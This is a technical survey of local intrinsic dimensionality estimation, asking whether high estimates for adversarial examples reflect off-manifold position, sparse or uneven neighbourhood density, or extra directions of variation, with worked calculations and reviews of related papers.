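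Ma and colleagues plot two points that each have 50 neighbours at a mean distance of 0.19, so their density measures are the same. The point that stands for an adversarial example has an estimated local intrinsic dimension of 4.36, and the one that stands for a normal example has 1.53. The scatter plot has only two dimensions, so 4.36 is too high to be a number of directions and must come from how closely the 50 distances bunch together.

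### Noise points around lines and planes

Von Brünken, Houle and Zimek had demonstrated the effect three years before the adversarial detector, in *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2015). They placed points on three lines and two planes in three-dimensional space and scattered noise points around them. The LID estimates for points on the lines and planes agreed well with the true dimensions of 1 and 2, while most of the noise points got substantially higher estimates. The scale in their plot of the estimates runs up to 17, although the space has only three dimensions.

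von Brünken and colleagues explain these values in terms of distances. From a noise point, large numbers of points on the lines and planes are at similar distances, so the distances do little to distinguish them. This is what the off-manifold formula predicts. The noise points are a useful test because their neighbours come mostly from lines and planes whose dimensions are known, so the high values can't reflect hidden directions in the data.

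The same team found a similar contrast in photographs. They took 1,000 objects, each with 72 photographs from different angles, and added one photograph of each object under markedly different lighting as an outlier. They represented each photograph by 612 numbers describing its colours and edges. When the estimates used 50 neighbours, they were typically below 5 for the ordinary photographs, while those for the outliers were between 10 and 20.

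Photographs that differ only in viewing angle should form something close to a loop, and a change of lighting would move a photograph off the loop. The off-manifold reading therefore fits well, but it is less certain than for the lines and planes because nobody knows the true shape of the set of photographs or how far the outliers lie from it.

### Moving two sets of data apart

Barua, Ma and colleagues (2019) used this effect in *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. For each real image, they estimated LID from its distances to generated images only, then averaged the estimates to get a score called CrossLID. CrossLID should be about the same as the average LID estimate among real images if the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, and higher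 if they lie elsewhere.

Barua and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters of real data in a plane and four different sets of generated points:

| Position of the generated points | CrossLID |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly, far from the real data | 15.16 |
| In two clusters, far from the real data | 7.33 |
| On one of the two real clusters | 4.78 |
| On both real clusters | 2.10 |

The points lie in two dimensions in every case. The first two rows show that the score depends on the arrangement of the generated points as well as their distance. Only the last score is close to 2, and it comes from the only arrangement in which every real point has generated points around it.

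In a cleaner test, they moved one of two identically shaped manifolds away from the other. CrossLID was close to 1 when the manifolds overlapped completely and tended to rise as they moved apart. Rotating one manifold relative to the other also raised it, although neither movement changes the dimension of either manifold.

Barua and colleagues explain the rise by noting that adding a positive constant to every neighbour distance increases the LID estimate. They describe CrossLID as sensitive to "differences in spatial position and orientation". The 2018 detector also measures distances from one set of images to another, since it compares adversarial examples with normal images. The average of its estimates for adversarial examples is a CrossLID score by the 2019 definition. The GAN paper therefore interprets this kind of number as separation, while the 2018 paper interpreted it as a property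 of adversarial regions.

### No theoretical LID off the manifold

At radii smaller than δ the ball contains no data, so r F′(r) / F(r) is zero divided by zero. Houle defines the growth rate only where F is positive, and Ma and colleagues state the same condition. At an input off the manifold, the growth rate therefore stops being defined before the radius reaches zero, so the input has no LID. As the radius shrinks toward δ, the growth rate rises past the ambient dimension and without limit.

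Ma and colleagues assume a dataset of normal images only, and they say that an adversarial example x′ very probably lies outside the manifold S, though very close to it. If the normal data lie exactly on manifolds and x′ lies off all of them, then there is no LID at x′. This undermines the claim that the theoretical LID of x′ "is the dimension of the adversarial subspace within which it resides".

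The claim needs LID to be much higher at x′ than at the original image x, and it still fails if normal images carry a little noise in every pixel. Suppose that this noise gives the data a positive and smoothly varying density everywhere near the manifold. Close enough to either point, the data then fill every dimension almost evenly, so for a CIFAR-10 image the LID is 3,072 at both x′ and x.

One could also define the LID at x′ with respect to the distribution of adversarial examples, using distances from x′ to other adversarial examples. However, an attack that smoothly changes each image on an m-dimensional manifold into one adversarial example produces a set of at most m dimensions, so the LID at x′ would usually be no higher than at x. The 2018 detector doesn't use distances between adversarial examples.

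Detection can still work without an LID, but the estimate is then not an approximation to a true value that better sampling would reveal.

### Bounds for a perturbed input

*Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe et al., 2021) gives a theoretical account of why perturbations raise LID. It derives lower and upper bounds on the LID of a perturbed input, and both rise with the size of the perturbation. The paper expresses that size as a ratio to another distance, so it differs from the off-manifold distance δ.

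They also tested the bounds on benchmark datasets, where the LID estimates rose with perturbation size. The off-manifold formula also predicts a rise. Moving an input straight off the manifold by twice the radius s of its original neighbourhood multiplies the growth rate at the edge of that neighbourhood by 5. The experiments therefore support a link between perturbation size and the estimate, but they don't show that the data vary in more directions around the perturbed inputs.

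The theorem assumes that the LID exists, is positive and is continuous at the perturbed point, and that F is positive at every radius in some interval starting at zero. An input off the manifold fails this last condition, since F is zero out to δ. Estimates cannot show whether the conditions hold, because the estimator returns a finite number for any set of positive distances that are not all equal, even if the limit does not exist. Noise in every pixel could make the conditions true, but with the smooth density described above, the LID would be D both before and after the perturbation, so any rise in the estimates would come from the growth rate at larger radii.

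## Can a sparse neighbourhood raise the estimate on the manifold itself?

An input on the manifold can get a high LID estimate if the data are sparser around it than a little further out. Its distance from the manifold is zero, so the effect described in the previous section is absent. The estimate depends on how the density changes within the ball that holds the k nearest neighbours, so a low density has no effect if it is uniform there.

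### Thinning the data evenly

Suppose we randomly discard 99 of every 100 data points on a sheet. The density falls by a factor of 100, and typical distances to neighbours grow by a factor of 10, because area grows with the square of distance. This rescaling leaves the LID estimate unchanged, as in the earlier example with four neighbours.

*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) shows why this holds for random points as well as for tidy examples. Each neighbour can be given a number, the volume of the ball that reaches it times the density. If the points are scattered evenly, these numbers behave like the arrival times of random events that occur once per unit of time on average, whatever the density. Dividing one number by another cancels the density, so an evenly sparse region gives the same estimates as an evenly dense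 one, with the same random scatter.

Ong and colleagues also prove that their estimator, which averages a function of such ratios over the dataset, approaches the true dimension even if the density is uneven. They add that Levina and Bickel's estimator has the same property. As the dataset grows, the balls shrink until the density inside each one is almost constant, but with a finite dataset they may be far too large for that. The proof also requires the density to stay above some positive minimum.

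### When the density changes inside the ball

On a flat manifold, the effect of uneven density follows from comparing the edge of the ball with its interior. The probability F(r) is the volume of the ball times the average density inside it. Widening the ball slightly adds a thin shell, whose probability depends on the average density at the rim. Putting both into r F′(r) / F(r) gives

ID(r) = m × (average density at the rim) / (average density inside the ball).

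The growth rate exceeds the manifold's dimension, m, whenever the rim of the neighbourhood is denser than the average inside it. On a two-dimensional sheet, a rim 50% denser than that average gives a growth rate of 3.

For a smooth density, the size of the effect depends on how the density's slope changes around the input. A constant slope has no effect, because the higher density on one side of the input cancels the lower density at the same distance on the other. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* lists density gradients as a source of bias in estimates at large k, but a gradient biases them only if it changes within the ball or the ball reaches an edge.

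The second derivatives do not cancel. Let p be the density at the input, and let Δp be the sum of its second derivatives in m perpendicular directions. Over a ball of radius r, the average square of each coordinate is r²/(m + 2), so the average density inside is p + r²Δp / (2(m + 2)), apart from smaller terms. Minne and Tewodrose (2019), in *Asymptotic Mean Value Laplacian in Metric Measure Spaces*, give the same rule for the average of any smooth function over a ball. Multiplying by the volume of the ball, V r^m, gives

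F(r) ≈ V r^m [p + r²Δp / (2(m + 2))].

The slope of ln F(r) against ln r is then

ID(r) ≈ m + r²Δp / ((m + 2)p).

The growth rate rises above m if the density, averaged over all directions, increases away from the input, and falls below m if it decreases. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026), a paper on how a network should spread its representations, derives the same expansion of F(r) with an extra term for the manifold's curvature.

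Low density makes the ball larger, which magnifies the effect of any unevenness in the density on the estimate. Where the density is even, sparsity adds nothing. With n data points, k/n is roughly p V r_k^m, where r_k is the k-distance, so r_k² is proportional to p^(−2/m). On a sheet (m = 2), an input with a hundredth of the density has a correction a hundred times larger for the same relative bend Δp/p.

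The LID estimate rises less than the growth rate at the k-distance, because it also includes smaller radii, where the correction is weaker. For small corrections, the estimate's rise is m/(m + 2) times the growth rate's, where m is the manifold's dimension, so it is half as large for a sheet. Off the manifold, the estimate rises more than the growth rate at the k-distance.

### A Gaussian cloud

The standard Gaussian, or bell curve, has a density proportional to exp(−|x|²/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre. Differentiating twice gives

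Δp/p = |x|² − m.

In two dimensions with r = 0.5, the approximate growth rate is 1.88 at the centre and 2.88 at |x| = 4. The exact values are 1.88 and 2.71, so the approximation is slightly too high in the tail. The growth rate is 2 at about |x| = 1.41. Closer to the centre, the density mostly falls with distance from the input, and further out it mostly rises.

But no estimator would use the same radius at both places. With 10,000 data points, a ball of radius 0.5 holds about 1,175 of them at the centre and fewer than one, on average, at |x| = 4. A ball there has to reach far into the cloud to hold 20 neighbours. The table gives exact growth rates for balls that hold 20 of the 10,000 points, and the LID estimate that each would give without random error.

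| Distance from the centre | Share of data further out | k-distance | Growth rate at the k-distance | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.17 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.54 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 1.34 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

At |x| = 4 the estimate is almost twice the true dimension of 2, although the input lies in the same plane as the data. At |x| = 3, which is more extreme than 99% of the data, the estimate is only 10% too high. Random error with 20 neighbours is about 22% and would hide that difference. In this example density therefore matters only for very extreme inputs, and a larger dataset removes most of the effect. With a million points and the same k, the estimate at |x| = 4 falls from 3.9 to 2.2.

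Estimators that add noise instead of counting neighbours have the same weakness. *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods* (Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues, 2024) analyses two of them, FLIPD and the earlier LIDL. Both infer the dimension from how quickly the density at a point changes as the noise increases. On a flat manifold, the error is t Δp/p, where t is the variance of the noise and p is now the density within the manifold after adding the noise. A ball of radius r has a variance of r²/(m + 2) in each direction, so for small t this error equals the correction for a ball with the same variance. The agreement suggests that the effect comes from looking at the data at a finite scale, whatever the method.

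Tempczyk and colleagues warn of "very high positive bias" where a Gaussian has very low probability. *LIDL* (2022) had already found numerically that, for a normal distribution on a line, the error grew rapidly with distance from the mean. The estimate can even exceed the ambient dimension. In one of Tempczyk and colleagues' examples, a three-dimensional Gaussian is a million times narrower in one direction than in another. Their formula gives an estimate that peaks at 3.56 for a point two standard deviations out in the narrowest direction, when the noise is slightly narrower than the data in that direction.

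Their results cover only flat manifolds, and they ran no tests on real data because nobody yet knows how to compute the correction for an arbitrary dataset. They also point out that one cannot just shrink the noise towards zero. Image brightness, for example, comes in discrete steps, and noise much smaller than a step gives no information about the shape of the data.

### Edges

A steady slope in the density cancels out only if there are data on both sides of the input. Suppose the data lie on a line and begin at the input, where the density is p and rises with slope s. Then F(r) = p r + s r²/2, and for small r the growth rate is about 1 + s r/(2p). The correction s r/(2p) shrinks in proportion to r instead of r², so removing it takes a much larger dataset.

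If the density falls linearly to zero at the edge, then F(r) = s r²/2 and the growth rate is 2 at every radius. The LID itself is therefore 2, although the data lie on a line, and collecting more data does not lower the estimate. More generally, if the density near an input is proportional to the distance raised to a power a, the LID is m + a. This is the only case on a manifold in which sparsity raises the LID itself as well as the estimate, and the condition in Ong and colleagues' theorem excludes it.

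A sharp edge, where an even density stops, instead lowers the estimate for inputs just inside it. Part of the neighbourhood's rim lies beyond the data, so the growth rate falls. On a line, an input at distance e from the end has a growth rate of r/(r + e) once the radius r exceeds e, which is 0.67 at r = 2e. Tempczyk and colleagues' formula for an evenly filled interval shows the same pattern, giving an estimate of about 0.71 instead of 1 for an input one noise standard deviation inside the end.

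### Gaps between clusters

Inputs between clusters of data are more likely to produce high estimates than inputs in the tail of a single cloud, because the density around them can rise sharply. Take two standard Gaussian clusters in a plane, with centres 6 apart, and an input midway between them. The density rises towards both clusters and falls off to the sides, but the rise is stronger (Δp/p = 3² − 2 = 7), and the growth rate at r = 0.5 is about 2.4. If the centres are less than 2.8 apart, the fall to the sides outweighs any rise towards the clusters, and the growth rate at the midpoint is slightly below 2.

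The effect is larger if the density rises in every direction. Suppose an input is at the centre of a sparse patch of radius 1 in a plane, and the data outside the patch are ten times as dense as those inside.

| k-distance | Growth rate at the k-distance | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| 1.2 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

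The estimate is correct while all the neighbours come from inside the patch. It rises sharply when the ball crosses into the dense region, then falls slowly back to 2 as the patch becomes a small part of the ball. The same input can therefore look ordinary or unusual depending on k. With a tenfold difference in density, the estimate never gets much above 5, so an estimate of 20 at such an input would require a much emptier patch.

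If m = 2 and the patch is completely empty with radius δ, F(r) is proportional to r² − δ², which is also the formula for an input at height δ above an evenly filled plane. The two inputs have the same distribution of neighbour distances, so no calculation that uses only those distances can distinguish a hole in the data from a position above the data. The match is exact only for m = 2, but in any dimension the growth rate is very high when the ball has just reached the data. The directions of the neighbours do differ, since the neighbours surround the input in the hole but all lie below the input above the plane.

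A second sheet of data has a similar effect on an input that lies on the first. If two parallel sheets are equally dense and a distance v apart, the growth rate is 2 up to r = v, jumps to 4 there, and falls back to 2.3 at r = 2v. For the noise-based estimators, Tempczyk and colleagues' formula gives a smaller rise of at most about 0.56, which occurs when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6v. The growth rate rises because the ball has become large enough to reach the second sheet, even though neither sheet is sparse.

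### Inliers and outliers

Houle defined how well a point fits among its neighbours by the difference between the growth rate and its limit, the LID. If the manifold has a fixed dimension near the point, a growth rate above the LID means that probability accumulates faster than it would on an evenly filled manifold, so the density rises with distance and the point is an outlier. A growth rate below the LID means that the density falls with distance, as it does from the middle of a cluster, and the point is an inlier.

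To compare points across different distances and dimensions, Houle applied the growth-rate formula to the growth rate itself. The result is called the second-order ID:

r ID′(r) / ID(r).

Second-order LID is positive for outliers and negative for inliers. For the two-dimensional Gaussian at radius r = 0.5, it is −0.13 at the centre and 0.43 at |x| = 4. Houle proves that it tends to zero as the radius shrinks, so, unlike LID, it is uninformative at radius zero and must be measured at a chosen nonzero radius.

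A growth rate above the manifold's dimension is weak evidence by itself that a point is an outlier. In a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, the 37% of points with |x| > 1.41 have growth rates above 2 at small radii, and that is too many to call them all outliers. Curvature can also raise the growth rate above the dimension. On an evenly filled circle of radius 1, which has dimension 1, the growth rate in straight-line distance is 1.10 at r = 1 and 1.34 at r = 1.5, so every point on the circle would count as an outlier at those scales.

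Inputs off the manifold are a more serious problem for this reading. They have no LID to compare with, and their growth rate falls as the radius grows, so their second-order ID is negative. At r = 2δ it is −0.67, which would mark a strong inlier under Houle's rule. The measure can therefore identify sparse neighbourhoods only among inputs known to lie on the manifold.

Houle wrote in 2015 that the second-order ID seemed to have no estimator, and later work by Houle and colleagues has mostly concerned LID itself. In *Relationships between Local Intrinsic Dimensionality and Tail Entropy*, Bailey, Houle and Ma connect LID to the entropy of the smallest neighbour distances, which could provide new ways to estimate LID. Bailey, Campello and Houle interpret LID as statistical odds based on density, with an even distribution as the baseline.

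GeoMLE seems to be the nearest thing to an estimator of the second-order ID. *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Gomtsyan, Mokrov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for another purpose, to remove the errors that uneven density and curvature cause. GeoMLE computes the LID estimate at an input for a range of values of k, fits a quadratic curve to the estimates against the k-distance, and takes the curve's value at distance zero as the dimension. It discards the rest of the curve, which describes how the estimate changes with radius and so contains roughly what the second-order ID measures. This discarded information could serve as an outlier score, though it would mix the effects of density and curvature.

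### How large the errors are in practice

Published tests mostly report averages over a dataset, which reveal little about individual inputs. At a fixed small radius, the upward and downward errors from a smooth density cancel on average, because the average of Δp/p over the data is the integral of Δp, which is zero if the density fades out smoothly. Gomtsyan and colleagues tested evenly and unevenly sampled five-dimensional spheres with 1,000 points each. The ordinary LID estimates averaged 4.8 with even sampling and 4.6 with uneven sampling, while GeoMLE gave 5.1 and 4.9. For 50-dimensional data, the ordinary estimates averaged 27.0 for both a Gaussian and an even distribution. Despite these small differences in the averages, the errors at the few inputs in sparse places could be much larger.

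Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that uneven sampling increased the bias of all the estimators they compared, especially on high-dimensional manifolds. The bias fell only on a group of manifolds with very uneven curvature. They suggest that the sample there had concentrated in a few dense regions and missed the most curved parts, which made the problem easier.

Curvature can raise or lower the estimate, depending on the manifold. *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) describes curvature as a cause of overestimation, and *LIDL* found an upward error on a circle at moderate noise levels. A straight line between two points on a curved surface is shorter than the path along it, so a ball reaches more of the surface than it would on a flat one. But a sphere also has less area within a given distance along its surface than a plane does. On the ordinary two-dimensional sphere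 these effects cancel exactly. On higher-dimensional spheres the second effect is larger, and for a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1 the growth rate at r = 1 is only 8.0 instead of 10.

One remedy is to choose the neighbourhood size separately for each input. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) uses the largest neighbourhood in which a statistical test finds no change in density. This should work well inside a cluster, where many points share nearly the same density. It can do much less for an input in the far tail, like the one at |x| = 4, where the density changes considerably before the neighbourhood contains even a few points.

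In high dimensions, estimates at ordinary inputs are mostly too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of various dimensions and found that the standard LID estimate was too low by an amount that grew with the true dimension. Changing k did not remove the error, and changing the ambient dimension made little difference. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) attributes such underestimates to neighbourhoods that occupy a sizable part of the region containing the data. Much of a neighbourhood's rim then lies beyond the edge of that region, as it does for an input near the end of a line. The estimate at a sparse input can therefore be much higher than at ordinary inputs and still be below the true dimension of the data.

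## Do adversarial inputs have extra directions of variation around them?

An input can get a high LID estimate because of its position or a sparse neighbourhood, even if the data vary in no new direction. Adversarial examples might still have extra directions around them, but these could be directions within the adversarial region or directions in which the nearby normal data vary. The adversarial region can have thousands of dimensions while the normal data nearby vary in only a few. An LID estimate made from distances to normal neighbours samples only the normal data.

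At the input layer, replacing the network with one that classifies the attacked image correctly would remove the adversarial region around the image. The image's distances to normal images would stay the same, and so would its LID estimate. In later layers the network does affect the estimate, but only by changing where the image and the normal data lie.

The extra-directions interpretation is most convincing when applied to the ordinary data. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack may move an image in directions where the nearby data become more complex. In a late layer, the attacked image might then lie among data with more independent features than the data around the original, and a higher estimate would be correct. However, most of the direct evidence is about the adversarial region.

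### Counting the directions open to an attacker

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) made the first direct count of adversarial directions. For each image, the study looked for as many mutually perpendicular changes as possible that each caused a misclassification. On a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with changes of Euclidean length up to 5, it found 44 such directions per image on average and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 transferred, meaning that they also made a second network misclassify the image. Random changes of length 5 within the space spanned by these directions caused errors in the first network 99% of the time, so the errors fill a connected region. Convolutional networks had fewer such directions, about 15 on average, of which about two transferred.

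The method treats the boundary of the correct class as flat near the image. Let s be the distance to the boundary in the direction that increases the model's error fastest, and let ε be the length of the change to the image. A change crosses the boundary if its component in that direction is at least s, which is a fraction s/ε of the change's length. If several changes are perpendicular to each other, the squares of these fractions can't add up to more than 1. The attacker therefore has at most (ε/s)² perpendicular directions that cross the boundary, and never more than the ambient dimension. If ε is twice s, the limit is four directions, and if ε is ten times s, the limit is 100.

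The count therefore measures how wide the misclassified region is as seen from the original image, within the limit on how far the attacker can move the image. It is not a dimension in the sense of LID. Beyond a flat boundary, a small change to any of the 784 pixels leaves the image misclassified, so the region has 784 dimensions whether the count is 4 or 100.

Later experiments also found many directions that fool larger models. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched for up to 100 perpendicular directions around each of 500 ImageNet photographs. On a standard network, it found more than 50 for 30% of the photographs. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, restricted attacks to randomly chosen coordinates. Success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the coordinates, or about 15,000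 for these photographs. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited to ε, success depended on ε times the square root of the share of coordinates available. An attacker with a quarter of the coordinates therefore needs changes twice as large, as the flat-boundary picture predicts.

An attacker can succeed in a great many directions with large enough changes, but the most efficient changes lie in a few. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives a small set of directions from the structure of the network at a given input. Removing those directions from the attacks cut their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

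Attacks also get easier as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found this consistently across datasets and network designs, but could not tell whether the data's geometry or the networks' design was responsible.

### Perceptual manifolds

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a much larger figure. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class, which for CIFAR-10 means with a probability above 0.9. This set need not be a manifold in the usual sense. For a standard network, the perceptual manifold of a class has an estimated 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while photographs of a class have about 10 by one estimator and about 24 by another.

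The paper calls this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, and proposes that it causes adversarial examples. If the region the network classifies as "cat" fills most of image space, part of it will be close to any photograph of a dog.

To sample a region, the researchers start from an image whose coordinates are random values between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that most increases the network's log-probability for the class, and stop when the network's confidence passes the threshold. They then apply two estimators to up to a million of these images.

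- The *participation ratio* uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions, and equals (Σλ)² / Σλ². Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.41.
- The *two-nearest-neighbour* estimator uses the ratio of each sample's second-nearest distance to its nearest. If the samples evenly fill d dimensions, the ratio exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d). Half of the ratios then exceed 1.41 in two dimensions, but in 20 dimensions half exceed only 1.035.

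The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate is at least 500 and was still rising with a million samples. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, and the noise images had to be changed more to reach those regions. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio was above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528.

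### How much comes from the starting images

These estimates depend heavily on where the sampling starts. One critic started from images of a single colour instead of noise and got about 3 dimensions from the participation ratio and about 13 from the two-nearest-neighbour estimator.

A short calculation suggests that this is because of the starting images, which would give similar estimates without any network. Pure noise varies equally in all 3,072 coordinates, and a million samples of it have a participation ratio of about 3,063. In standard networks, the search moves the noise only a short way before it reaches the threshold, so the samples keep almost all their original variation. A uniform colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a set of such images has a participation ratio of at most 3.

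This does not explain the results for the most robust networks. Where their regions had the fewest dimensions, the noise images moved a squared distance of about 600, which is more than the average of 512 between two noise images. Samples that move this far need not keep their original variation, so the drop to about 250 dimensions probably does reflect something about those networks.

The critic also objects that, for the human side of the comparison, the paper measures the dimension of photographs, not of the set of images that people would recognise. A photograph of a cat with faint noise in every pixel still looks like a cat, so the set that people recognise also has 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. Faint noise raises the two-nearest-neighbour estimate but has little effect on the participation ratio, which rises if strong noise surrounds a recognisable object. The critic got both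 estimators to give about 250 for the set that people recognise. A high dimension also doesn't guarantee a large volume, since thin tubes could pass close to every point in image space and fill very little of it.

The network's region also has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. The estimates therefore describe the shape of a sample from the region, and that shape depends on how one draws the sample. When the researchers repeated the search from photographs, it moved them slightly less far than it had moved noise, but they did not check whether the dimension estimates changed.

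*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence that the starting point is not the whole explanation. Its method relies on the fact that two flat spaces placed at random usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the ambient dimension. In three dimensions, for example, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. To estimate the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a target class, they took a training image from a different class, chose a random flat space through it, and searched that space for an image that the network would assign to the target class. The smaller the space in which the search succeeds, the higher the dimension of the class region.

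This method estimated more than 3,000 dimensions for every CIFAR-10 class region, and drawing the starting images from different distributions made no difference. However, the method measures how large a region looks from the starting image, so a region can get a high value partly because it is close to that image.

Fort and colleagues also report a participation ratio of about 260 for photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class, compared with about 10 in the 2026 paper. They found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to noise and image corruption, whereas the 2026 paper found that networks with lower-dimensional regions were more robust to attacks. Both findings could be true, since they concern different kinds of robustness and different estimators, but they make it hard to treat 3,060 as a fixed property of a network. It is well established that an attacker has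 many directions to choose from, but none of these experiments measured how ordinary data vary around an attacked image.

### Random noise as a control

Changing every coordinate of an image is not enough to raise its estimated local intrinsic dimension at the softmax layer, as Ma and colleagues' noisy control images show.

A defender of the extra-directions reading could reply that the network filters out random noise. In 3,072 dimensions, the component of random noise along any direction chosen in advance is typically about 1/55 of the noise's length. An attack of the same length along the direction that increases the model's error fastest therefore moves the input about 55 times as far in that direction as random noise typically does. Measurements by Tramèr and colleagues support this reply. On MNIST, the distance from an image to the model's boundary was shortest in adversarial directions,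 longer towards images of other classes, and longest in random directions. Random noise will therefore usually leave an image in the region of its own class, while an attack of the same size moves it out.

This is a good reply, but it changes the claim, which now depends on whether the attack moves the image to a different part of the representation, not on how many coordinates the attack can use. Such a move can also raise the estimate just by changing the image's distances to normal data, as the off-manifold examples showed. The noise control cannot separate these explanations, because the noisy images hardly moved at the softmax layer.

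If noise does add directions but the estimate is too coarse to detect them, the estimate would be poor evidence that attacks add directions.

A more informative control would use noise strong enough to move the representation as far as the attack does. If the estimates then matched, the size of the move would be enough to explain them. If the attack still gave higher estimates, something else about the new location would matter, though not necessarily extra directions. The speech experiments come closest to this control, but they matched the noise and the attack by sound energy rather than by how far each moved the representation.

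### Adding features can lower the estimate

Adding a feature to data can lower its LID, as Hashem, Rashidi and colleagues found in *Characteristics of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality (LID) in Subspaces*. This should never happen if LID counts the ways in which data can vary. They estimated LID for individual researchers in a set of 641 people who work on data mining. Micheline Kamber's estimate was 10.85 with two features, number of citations and h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has). Adding a third feature, the average number of co-authors per paper, lowered it to 5.2.

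Two features can't provide 10.85 directions. Kamber was an outlier on these features, so her distances to other researchers bunched together, as in the ruler example. The third feature alone gave a lower estimate, 3.39, which is still too high for a single feature. When all three features were used, the third largely determined her neighbours. Of her 100 nearest neighbours on all three, 81 were among her nearest on the third feature but not on the first two.

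Hashem and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. For each of two features, they generated a set of distances from an input to 10,000 points, then combined the two sets using Pythagoras's theorem.

| How the two features relate | LID estimate, first feature | LID estimate, second feature | LID estimate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, similar scale | 4.87 | 6.35 | 10.18 |
| Correlated, similar scale | 3.78 | 6.35 | 6.46 |
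| Independent, first on a scale eight times larger | 4.87 | 6.35 | 5.70 |
| Correlated, first on a scale eight times larger | 3.80 | 6.35 | 3.93 |

The estimates roughly add up only in the first row. If two features are independent, and the probability of a distance below r grows as r^a for one and r^b for the other, then the probability that both distances are below r grows as r^(a+b). A correlated feature adds less, because points close on one feature tend to be close on the other. A feature on a much smaller scale hardly affects which points are nearest, so the combined estimate stays close to the estimate for the larger-scale feature.

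Extra directions therefore raise the estimate reliably only if the data vary along them independently, and by amounts comparable to the distances between neighbours. An attacker's freedom to change thousands of pixels doesn't meet these conditions by itself, because it determines which images the attack can produce but doesn't change how the normal images vary.

### Where the data do vary in more directions

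The extra-directions reading is correct when an attack moves an input among data that vary in more ways. In the earlier example of handwritten digits, the 8s varied in more ways than the 1s. If an attack placed a 1 among the 8s in some layer, a higher estimate there would reflect extra directions in the data. But an attack that placed an 8 among the 1s should lower the estimate. If both kinds of attack were equally common, these changes would largely cancel, so they could not explain why adversarial images had higher estimates as a group. Comparing the estimates for each pair of original and predicted classes would show whether they rise and fall in this way.

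Crossing manifolds also provide extra directions, as Ma and colleagues expected, but the LID estimate detects them poorly. At the point where two evenly filled lines cross, the growth rate is only 1, as shown earlier. If the lines cross at right angles, the angle-based estimator of Thordsen and Schubert gives 2. Half the pairs of arrows lie along the same line and half are perpendicular, so the mean squared cosine is one half.

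If the input moves a short way along one of the lines, its distance-based estimate can rise above 1 once the ball reaches the other line. By the same kind of calculation as for the plane, the estimate peaks at about 1.5 when the k-distance is about 1.4 times the distance to the crossing, then falls back towards 1. The second line does add a real direction of variation, but the estimate rises only because the input is now off that line.

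## Do adversarial inputs lie off the manifold, and does the estimate follow their position?

If position explains the high LID estimates of adversarial examples, these inputs must lie off the data manifold, and the estimate must rise with their distance from it. Most research on their position concerns pixel space, where an attack often changes the estimate very little. On CIFAR-10, the estimates separate adversarial examples from normal images in the last layers of the network, where far fewer studies have measured position.

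### From pockets to tilted boundaries

Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013. They suggested that these inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet nearly every image has one close by. They compared them to the rational numbers, which lie close to every number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn this analogy into a classifier that sorts numbers by sign but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier gets a perfect test score even though errors lie arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin object that the analogy doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule.

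In their own, simpler explanation, the data occupy a thin sheet, and the boundary between two classes cuts through the sheet and continues beyond it, where no data fix its angle. Suppose two classes lie at −1 and 1 on a horizontal line. A vertical boundary through the middle is a distance of 1 from each class. A boundary tilted by 84 degrees from vertical still separates the classes correctly, but it passes within about 0.1 of each, and the shortest path to it leads almost straight off the line. An attacker who stays on the line still has to travel a distance of 1 to reach it.

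*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) used neural networks that assign a probability to every possible image, and found that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions, whatever the attack or the target network. However, an image can have low probability because it is off the manifold or because it is in a sparse part of the manifold, so this result fits both the distance and the low-density readings.

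### Distances from a known manifold

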